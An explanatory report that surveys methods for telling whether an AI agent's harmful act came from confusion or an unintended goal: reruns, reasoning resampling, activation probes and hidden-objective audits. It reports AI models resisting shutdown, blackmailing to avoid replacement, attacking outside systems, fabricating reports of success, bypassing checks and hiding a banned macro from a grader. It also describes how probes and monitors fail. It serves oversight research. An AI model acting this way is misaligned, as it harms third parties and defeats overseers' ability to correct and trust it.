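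The 7% is less alarming than it looks, because a model that looked at a file before shutting down counted as non-compliant. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so Gemini's 93% isn't comparable to o3's 79%. The clarified prompt gave shutdown priority, but it also included an instruction to keep requesting tasks, because Gemini had sometimes stopped calling the tool altogether, believing this was how to comply. That instruction may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

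Palisade replied that it had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive, and it agreed that a drive to complete the task explained much of it. But it had tried the instruction giving shutdown precedence, and this did not eliminate resistance in every model. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. Palisade also argued more broadly that a long enough search will easily find a prompt that removes a behaviour, so reaching zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Likewise, if the operator rewrites the signature rule nine times before the agent obeys, she should report all nine attempts and confirm the last wording on fresh runs.

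A commenter on Palisade's post did such a search openly. The commenter suspected that the models were behaving as though a hidden grader would mark them, as in training, and rewrote the instructions to award points for allowing shutdown. Shutdown avoidance fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. Adding a warning that the model would never run again barely changed these results, though a similar warning had substantially increased resistance in Palisade's tests. The commenter had tuned the prompt partly on codex-mini and clarified other confusing details at the same time, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the points.

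The two sides therefore disagree less about the survival drive than about how to describe the remaining behaviour. Ambiguity explains Gemini's behaviour well but codex-mini's poorly, since few people would misread the instruction codex-mini was given. A model that puts finishing its task above a clear order to stop is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, even if different wording can make it stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results with twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

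A commenter's objection to the Google DeepMind experiment applies to every rerun of this kind. The commenter argued that a model may recognise that staying switched on helps it finish its task, and not resist shutdown only because an explicit instruction outweighs that reason. The instruction would then change one behaviour but not the reasoning behind it. At the hospital, a clear signature rule might make the agent wait for signatures but still cancel transfers, so the operator has to rerun the cancellations separately.

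### Consistent errors

Reruns also supply the data for the split between bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues use in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Their measure of incoherence is variance's share of the total error over a set of questions:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction. An agent that orders 500 bags too many in each of four runs has an incoherence of 0. Suppose another agent misses by +100, +300, −500 and +500 bags. Its average miss is 100, so its squared bias is 10,000, while its mean squared error is 150,000. The remaining 140,000 is variance, and dividing it by the mean squared error gives an incoherence of 0.93. A steady preference for a full warehouse would explain those orders poorly.

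For a yes-or-no act, incoherence adds nothing to a simple count of the runs in which the agent misbehaves. If that share is $q$, the agent's mean squared error is $q$, its squared bias is $q^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$, so its incoherence is $1-q$. The agent that skipped 18 of 20 signatures scores $1 - 18/20 = 0.1$.

Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

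A low score is weak evidence of a goal, because every rerun starts from the same saved text, including any errors in it. If the stock feed wrongly returned zero, even a loyal agent will order too much in all 20 runs. The operator learns more by replacing the zero with the true figure and seeing whether the agent still orders too much. Measuring bias also requires a correct amount to compare against, and during a flood the hospital's own staff might disagree about how much fluid to order.

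High incoherence doesn't rule out a goal either. An agent with the goal of keeping a warehouse full might cancel a transfer in one run, order from a new supplier in the next and delay a delivery in the third. It looks erratic if the operator scores its methods instead of the final stock level, which is consistent across runs.

### Replaying real incidents

The shutdown experiments used maths problems. In 2026, Anthropic applied the method to real incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.

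In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning trace. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

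Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the attack in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less frequent. When Anthropic inserted a line stating flatly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

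The two results can be reconciled. A model that writes that its target "might" be real could still think a simulation likelier, so the first change may have only partly changed its belief. Even on that reading, the model was willing to run a serious risk of harming strangers to complete an exercise. Anthropic calls this recklessness combined with biased reasoning, and found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task.

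Claude Opus 4.7 differed in that it recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When given a registration record for a long-established business, it still engaged the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read public pages or user data. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's actions depended on a false belief about permission, so this looks much more like confusion, although it hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

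The position of a correction can affect whether a model follows it. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it has recently been doing. *Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations into worrying behaviour by open models, attributes one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a similar tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it.

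The result of a restart just before the harmful act may therefore reflect the agent's earlier steps as well as its motive. The hospital's operator should also restart the agent from a point before it first considered cancelling a transfer. If the agent cancels after the late restart but seldom after the early one, the cancellation is due more to the steps it had already taken than to a standing preference.

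### Resampling the reasoning

An investigator can also restart a model partway through its reasoning to test whether a stated reason had any effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four open-weight models in a test where a model facing replacement discovers an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they discarded everything from that point on and had the model continue 100 times.

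Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may write the same thought again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the thought stayed out of the trace, then compared the final actions $A$ with and without it:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid S \text{ absent}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S \text{ present})\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. For sentences about self-preservation, such as one in which the model put its survival above ethics, $D_{\text{KL}}$ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those thoughts also disappeared after one to four attempts. Sentences in which the model planned its email to the executive had more influence.

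This is good evidence that the dramatic sentences weren't causing the blackmail, but weaker evidence that the models had no preference for survival, because a preference could shape the plan without appearing in any sentence that could be deleted.

Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten edits can mislead. The sentences they wrote and inserted to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or overwrote them. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had far larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An investigator who typed "I should check the signature rule" into the purchasing agent's reasoning and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the rule had no influence on the agent's decision.

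Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning can also change its behaviour regardless of what the sentence says. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model at the point where it had stopped an attack, the model stopped again in 5.5% of runs. It stopped in 14% of runs when a neutral sentence was added to its reasoning. A neutral edit of about the same length is therefore a sensible control.

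The hospital can't resample the reasoning behind the cancelled transfers because that part of the trace is blank, so it can only change the agent's surroundings. To resample the reasoning behind the order, it would need help from the developer, who holds the raw trace.

### When one change is too few

Behaviour with several causes can persist when any one of them is removed. *Why did my model do that?* gave the model Kimi K2.5 a funding email to improve, along with a document revealing that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but lowered the rate once other factors had been removed.

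The purchasing agent could have both a faulty stock feed and an ambiguous rule, either of which is enough to produce an oversized order. An operator who corrected only one would still see an oversized order and might think the agent was pursuing its own goal. If correcting each one separately changes nothing, she should correct both together before drawing that conclusion.

A stronger test looks for a result that only one explanation predicts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a check blocked Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work because of errors already in the software. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It cheated less as the number of errors fell, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never advised another person to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if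 it had misunderstood the task.

To look for signs that Kimi knew its developer would object, the researchers then let it choose how closely a reviewer would inspect its work. A model with something to hide should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi never did. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of deliberate misalignment. They also warned that the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing. A researcher on *Why did my model do that?* later discussed another case, in which confusion seemed to explain o3's behaviour, and wrote that this explanation fitted the evidence but was "far from conclusive".

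The same approach would help with the clinics' transfers. The operator can vary stock and patient need separately and see which one affects the cancellations. An agent that wants a full warehouse should cancel transfers whenever they would lower the stock, even with no patients waiting at the hospital and many at the clinics, while an agent protecting patients should let those transfers go through.

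### Rerunning a crisis

An operator who needs only the agent's next decision can do 20 or even 300 reruns in parallel, which might take minutes once the saved state loads. Long episodes are harder to rerun. The runs that Anthropic investigated had each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so it replayed short stretches from chosen points. Its fuller assessment came more than a month after the first account.

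Live services are a common obstacle because they can't be returned to their earlier state. The suppliers' stock has changed since the flood, and their staff have answered the agent's emails. The hospital can play back saved replies as long as the agent repeats its original actions, but once it does something new, someone has to invent the reply. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the missing responses, and acknowledges that imperfect simulations may produce unrepresentative behaviour. The record may also omit conditions that seemed unimportant at the time, such as a slow connection or a second agent competing for the same stock.

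The agent may also notice that the emergency isn't real. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply. With an advance warning, it failed to comply less often, but it wondered this in 89% of the remaining failures. When Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, they took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the test can't establish how they would act in a real incident. But suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance at nearly the same rate whether or not it remarked that it might be in a test. The operator can make the same comparison by sorting her reruns according to whether the agent made such a remark.

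These reruns require the original model. OpenAI had locked away the model behind most of the July attack before outside investigators could rerun it, and a newer version is a poor substitute. When Anthropic replayed the turn where Opus 4.7 had first found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. If the hospital's developer updates the agent overnight, clean reruns the next morning may be evidence only about the updated agent.

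## Activation probes: what they detect, how fast and how reliably

The purchasing agent wrote no reasoning before it cancelled the clinics' transfers, so the operator has none to read or resample. But the network computed activations as it produced each cancellation, and the developer can recompute them from the saved text and weights. An activation probe turns these activations into a score for one property almost instantly. Existing probes are mostly built to detect dishonest statements or dangerous requests, but the operator needs to know what the agent intended by the cancellations.

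### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probes are linear, which means that they compute a weighted sum. Building and using one takes six steps.

1. Collect labelled examples, some with the property and some without.
2. Feed each example through the model and save the activation vector $h$ (the list of numbers at one layer, often near the middle) for every token.
3. Learn a weight for each number in the vector, plus one offset, so that examples with the property score high and the rest score low.
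4. Score every token of a new text with those weights.
5. Combine the token scores into one score for the whole text, for example by averaging them or taking the highest.
6. Run the probe on ordinary text and set an alarm threshold that only a chosen share of it exceeds, such as 1%.

The score for one token is

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the offset. Suppose a vector had only three numbers, $h = (2, -1, 3)$, with $w = (0.5, 1, 0.4)$ and $b = -0.7$. The score would be $1 - 1 + 1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$. A real vector has thousands of numbers. During training, the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score to a probability, here 0.62, and the computer adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

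Step 5 causes a lot of trouble in long texts. If 100 suspicious tokens score +10 in a text of 900,000 tokens and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999, so the probe raises no alarm. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but then one fluke anywhere in the text is enough for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a fluke, 59% of harmless texts that long would trigger the probe.

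### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting users who asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those buried in very long ones. A design that relied on the highest scores missed none of the attacks in very long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

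The design they selected computes weighted averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The table compares this design with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers simply asked to classify the prompt.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
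| Attacks in short prompts missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe does about as well as the language model on short attacks and better on very long ones. It does far worse when an attacker disguises the request. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by using the probe's answer when its score was extreme and sending the remaining 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

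Cybersecurity experts could label examples for these probes by reading a prompt and deciding whether the user was asking for an attack. Nobody can label an agent's purpose that easily, so a probe for intent would lack this advantage. The Gemini probes also classify what the user wants, so the hospital could not use even a perfect one to learn why its agent cancelled the transfers.

### Seconds to run, much longer to build

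In live use, the model has already computed the activations, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication for each number in the vector. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model needs for the same job. After an incident, the developer first has to run the saved transcript back through the model, but could still have a score within minutes if the weights are loaded and the probe is already trained.

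Building a probe takes much longer than running one, mostly because of the examples it needs. The Gemini team needed expert-labelled attacks, harmless questions that resembled attacks, and separate test sets that differed from the training data. It trained each design from 100 random starting points because the results varied between them. Training on both short and very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones alone. A developer without a suitable probe when an emergency starts won't be able to build and validate one within a few hours.

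### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect dishonesty in the model itself. Their training data paired true statements with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Because every statement was true, the probe could not just learn to tell true sentences from false ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used the same data to reproduce the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

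The test cases were more elaborate. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Others involve role-play, or sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses these cases to study how well a probe trained on role-play transfers to the others. In that study, GPT-4o labels each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers drop the ambiguous ones. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it excludes cases like the operator's skipped signature.

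*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the hospital's situation. The researchers gave agents everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Amazon, then applied pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another wrote its own "return label" file, sent that, and told the user it had sent the real one. An automated auditor compared each report with what the agent had seen and done, and did not count an honestly reported failure as deception.

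Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on these labels. For false claims, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive case would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97.9% of the time. But when they set the threshold so that only 1% of neutral turns would trigger the probe, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs (7 of 37). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

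Those false positive rates understate how often the probe would flag a harmless run, because they apply to each turn and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If turns triggered the probe independently, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs ($1 - 0.99^{16}$), and a 5% rate would flag 56%.

This probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that made the false claim. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model. This suits a hospital that can't get at its agent's weights, since anyone can download GLM-4.7-Flash. However, the probe can only pick up what a reader of the transcript might notice, such as a claim of success that follows an error message. It would miss a purpose that the agent computed but never wrote down.

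A probe that works on one kind of lie may fail on another. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers several kinds, and defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false. Zhang and colleagues cite it, along with a 2026 follow-up, as evidence that detectors' performance depends on the setting and the type of lie. A change in writing style may also make a probe fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) checks for this with honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate, sarcastic and formal academic, and compares the probe with a simple classifier that sees only the text. Any developer could run the same comparison, and if the text-only classifier does equally well, there is little reason to trust that the probe has found anything beyond what the text reveals.

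### The trouble with labels

All these results depend on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

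Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex than a plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants in harsher language, which fooled the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might only have learned to write that way about certain people. They think the second is more likely, but telling the two apart would take a separate investigation.

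Role-play can also cause fiction to be counted as lying. A prompt from a widely used honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified material and has a reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response began, "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight." Its later assurances would count as lies under the test, but a model that adds stage directions is probably writing fiction. The insider-trading case has a similar weakness, since its prompt also casts the model as a character.

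A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. They conclude that Gemini had probably accepted the claim, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. If a researcher labelled that answer as a lie, a probe trained on it would learn to flag honest mistakes as deception, which is the error an operator most wants to avoid in a crisis.

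Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Labels taken from the reasoning trace are fairly dependable for current models, but they miss any deception the model doesn't write down. Training a model to lie may only teach it a new automatic response. Detecting known falsehoods is easier than detecting intent, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. They conclude that nobody can currently check whether probes trained on simple lies will also detect strategic ones. A developer would want that check before shutting down a hospital's purchasing because of a probe score.

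### Deception is a different question

Even a perfect deception probe would not distinguish a confused agent from one pursuing a goal, because either can be honest or dishonest about what it is doing.

| | Honest report | Dishonest report |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The agent orders too much because the feed returned zero, and gives that as its reason | The agent's order fails because of an error, and it invents a confirmation number |
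| Goal pursuit | The agent writes that it is keeping the warehouse full | The agent keeps the warehouse full and blames the feed |

The probe detects whether an agent is being deceptive, but the operator needs to know whether it is pursuing an unintended goal, and real agents have done one without the other. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GLM 5.3 FlashX failed to return an Amazon order because of login errors, then reported success with made-up return numbers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing an unintended goal, yet they often wrote in their traces that the attack was out of bounds and rarely reasoned about hiding from humans.

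A deception probe could still help with the narrow question of whether the agent believed what it wrote. If the agent wrote that the warehouse was empty, a low score on that sentence would be some evidence that it believed so, while a high score would suggest that it was using the stock feed as an excuse. Neither score would explain the cancelled transfers, for which the agent gave no reason.

No published probe seems to separate confusion from goal pursuit. Zhou and colleagues (2026), whose method Zhang and colleagues adapted, appear to have come closest. They train probes on several indicators of misaligned reasoning, but those indicators don't identify what caused an act.

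To train a probe for the operator's question, researchers would need pairs of episodes in which agents did the same harmful thing for different reasons. For example, an otherwise loyal agent might over-order because of a falsified feed, while an agent with accurate figures might over-order because it preferred a full warehouse. The pairs would have to span many kinds of work, or the probe might learn only to spot a feed that returns zero. The training data should also include agents whose users had asked for a full warehouse, so that the probe didn't treat every steady objective as unintended.

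The goal-pursuing half of the training examples would be hard to produce. Researchers could implant a preference through extra training, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for *AuditBench*, but that changes the network's weights, so the probe might learn to recognise the extra training instead of the goal. Rerunning harmful episodes with the model's false beliefs corrected could supply more natural examples. If a correction stopped the harmful act, researchers would label the episode as confusion. If the act persisted after every plausible correction, they could label it as possible goal pursuit, but never be certain. A large collection may not be necessary, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues, but a handful of wrongly labelled examples could make the probe misleading.

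There may also be no common pattern for such a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays a tactic called a discovered attack. An opponent can learn to expect the tactic, even though the program chooses each move by a fresh search and no part of it represents "discovered attack". Similarly, filling a warehouse and chasing a test score might both be unintended goals but have nothing in common inside the network.

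### When the emergency upsets the probe

A flood puts the purchasing agent in conditions it never met in training, and probably puts the probe in conditions it never met either. Suppose the unfamiliar text moves the agent's activations by some amount $\delta$. The probe's score then changes by

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b - (w \cdot h + b) = w \cdot \delta$$

whatever the agent is trying to do. A small change can matter a great deal. If harmless scores follow a normal curve and the threshold lets through 1% of them, moving every score up by one standard deviation raises the false positive rate to about 9%. Moving them up by two raises it to about 37%. If the scores move down instead, the probe starts to miss cases. The Gemini probe that went from missing 14% of attacks to missing 99% shows how bad this can get, and all that had changed was the surrounding text.

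The errors would also occur together. If a hundred hospitals used the same model during the same flood, their scores would change in similar ways, so many simultaneous alarms could easily all be false.

The developer can check for this by running the probe on agents that are coping with the same flood and whose work people have already reviewed. If none of 300 harmless transcripts triggers an alarm, the false positive rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, by the same arithmetic that applied to clean reruns. If 30 do, the developer should raise the threshold or ignore the probe. Collecting 300 reviewed transcripts during a flood would not be easy, which is one reason to record harmless behaviour in emergency drills beforehand.

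### Ninety-nine false alarms

Even a good probe produces many false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose a developer has 10,000 agents running, of which 100 are pursuing an unintended goal. A probe that detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No unintended goal | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
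| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Of the 194 alarms, 99 are false, so an alarm raises the chance that an agent has an unintended goal from 1% to 49%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.05%. Investigators can therefore examine 194 agents instead of 10,000. But if the developer shut down every agent with an alarm, it would cut off 99 harmless agents and leave running five that have unintended goals.

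Published probes don't reliably reach those rates on realistic cases. At the 18.9% detection rate that Zhang and colleagues found, the probe would catch about 19 of the 100 agents. If the 1% false positive rate applied independently to each of 16 turns, the probe would also flag about 1,470 harmless agents.

The proportion of true alarms also depends on how often the model deceives. Zhang and colleagues' auditor classified 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's runs under pressure as deceptive, compared with 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude Opus 5's. If a deception probe had the rates in the table, about 63% of its flags on Astra runs would be correct, compared with 97% on Gemini runs. These deception rates come from tests designed to tempt agents, so the hospital's own rate would probably be lower.

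The operator's agent has already done something harmful, so the chance that it has an unintended goal is higher than 1% before anyone runs the probe. The false positive rate is probably higher too, because a confused agent that breaks rules looks more like the target than an agent that is working normally. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. If the operator's probe detected 95% of unintended goals and wrongly flagged 6.7% of confused agents, an alarm would multiply the odds of an unintended goal by about 14, compared with 95 in the table.

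### Turning activations into text

A probe can only look for a property that somebody thought of in advance. Newer methods try to describe whatever the activations contain.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested one on a model trained to make the user guess the word "tree" without using it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle identified both the goal and the secret word. Such an oracle seems well suited to the hospital case, because someone could ask it what the agent was trying to achieve when it cancelled the transfers.

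However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If the oracle reported that the agent wanted to keep stock in the warehouse, it might only be restating the cancellation order rather than detecting a goal. The developer should therefore put the same question to an ordinary model that has only the transcript. If both give the same answer, the activations may have added no information.

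Anthropic developed a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description earns a greater reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, but the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as it went on.

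Anthropic used the method in 2026 when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and some of the cases resemble the operator's problem. In one, testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result, which could look like deliberate concealment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of the network confirmed that it had relied on that earlier answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't set out to deceive. The evidence that it had no plan to deceive is weaker, because it rests on the descriptions not mentioning deception earlier.

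Mythos Preview gave a more worrying result in a training task that prohibited macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the descriptions of its activations, the line was a trick to mislead an imagined grader. The model wrote none of this in its output, so a reader of the trace would have found only an odd line of code.

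The method also uncovered confusion in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language, often before any evidence of it appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

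The descriptions often contain false details. For example, when given a set of passages about Korean historical records, the system named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could only test this for claims about the text, because there is no independent record of a model's thoughts to check against. They therefore advise using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means. They sometimes tested a hypothesis by editing a description, converting it back into activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. In one toy example, replacing "reward" with "penalty" made the model much more likely to follow the user's instructions.

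The method could also help the operator judge her reruns, because it can detect signs that a model suspects a test even when that suspicion doesn't appear in the trace. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, it flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing tests. If it flagged most of the hospital's reruns but not the original episode, the reruns would be poor evidence of how the agent behaves when it believes the emergency is real.

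None of this can be set up from scratch in an emergency, because someone first has to train the two extra models for each model they want to study. Anthropic has released trained versions for some popular open models, so a hospital that runs one of those could begin at once. A hospital that runs any other model would depend on its developer having already trained them.

### Asking the model whether it meant it

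It would be much simpler to ask the agent whether it meant to cancel the transfers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer to such a question has any connection to its earlier activations.

He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the exchange but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and made up a reason for having thought of it.

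Across 50 sentence-word pairs, adding the pattern for the matching word reduced these denials in Claude Opus 4.1. Adding it after the forced reply did not, so the model was apparently checking what it had computed before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.

This is far from a usable test of intent. Lindsey made a model claim responsibility for a word that he had written, so a sincere-sounding "yes" can be wrong, and a model with something to hide could also lie. He calls the ability highly unreliable. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and named a pattern he had inserted only about 20% of the time, even under the best settings. He used only a few prompts, inserted patterns that a model would never encounter in ordinary use, and studied single words rather than plans that unfold over several hours.

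Even a perfect version of this test would not answer the operator's question, because "intended" in this experiment means that an output matches what the model was about to produce. By that definition, an agent that thought the warehouse was empty intended its sixfold order just as much as one that wanted the warehouse full. The test could help with a different kind of fault, such as the training run in which Claude worked out 24 and kept writing 48, or show whether somebody had inserted a cancellation that the agent never wrote.

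## Hidden-objective audits: what they find and how long they take

Asking the agent whether it meant to cancel the transfers could, at best, explain only that act. The operator also needs to know whether the agent has a standing preference for a full warehouse, because that would affect every future order. A hidden-objective audit looks for such a preference. In published trials, auditors have needed between two hours and several days of work, and they have often missed goals that researchers had planted.

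### How an audit runs

Auditors begin by listing goals that would explain what the agent did. The agent might have cancelled the transfers to keep the warehouse full, to favor the main hospital over the clinics, or to keep transport costs low.

Interviewing the model can add to the list, but a confession is weak evidence by itself. According to the auditors' instructions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted behaviour will still invent a goal if its system prompt says it has one. Invented goals tend to be generic and change between answers, whereas a model with a planted behaviour tends to name the same goal repeatedly. It therefore makes sense to ask in many fresh conversations and see whether one specific answer recurs.

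The auditors then look for evidence by putting the model in varied situations and searching its training data by meaning instead of exact wording. In the purchasing agent's data, they might find exercises that rewarded high stock levels. OpenAI made a similar search after the July attack. Auditors may also inspect the model's activations, mostly for ideas about what to test.

Finally, the auditors test each candidate goal's predictions in situations they haven't yet examined. An agent whose goal is a full warehouse should also overstock a school kitchen, and should stop over-ordering once the shelves are full, even if patients still lack supplies. An agent that misread the signature rule has no reason to do either. The hospital could run these tests itself, but it would need the developer's help to search the training data.

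### One goal behind 52 habits

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one group trains a goal into a model and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It learned of 52 supposed flaws from invented documents in its training text. For example, reward models supposedly favoured recipes with chocolate and marked down advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to keep its goal secret.

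An auditor who noticed all the chocolate had found a symptom, but to win had to work out that one goal caused that habit and many otherwise unrelated ones. The hospital has the same problem, because its oversized order, skipped signature and cancelled transfers could all come from one goal or be separate faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the goal. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours, which was not enough for one team. Several people could do that much work in a day or two, but the operator has to decide about the agent's credentials much sooner.

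### Auditing agents

Researchers can measure how much each tool helps by having an AI agent play the same auditing game repeatedly, starting afresh each time. A human team can play each game only once, because it then knows the answer.

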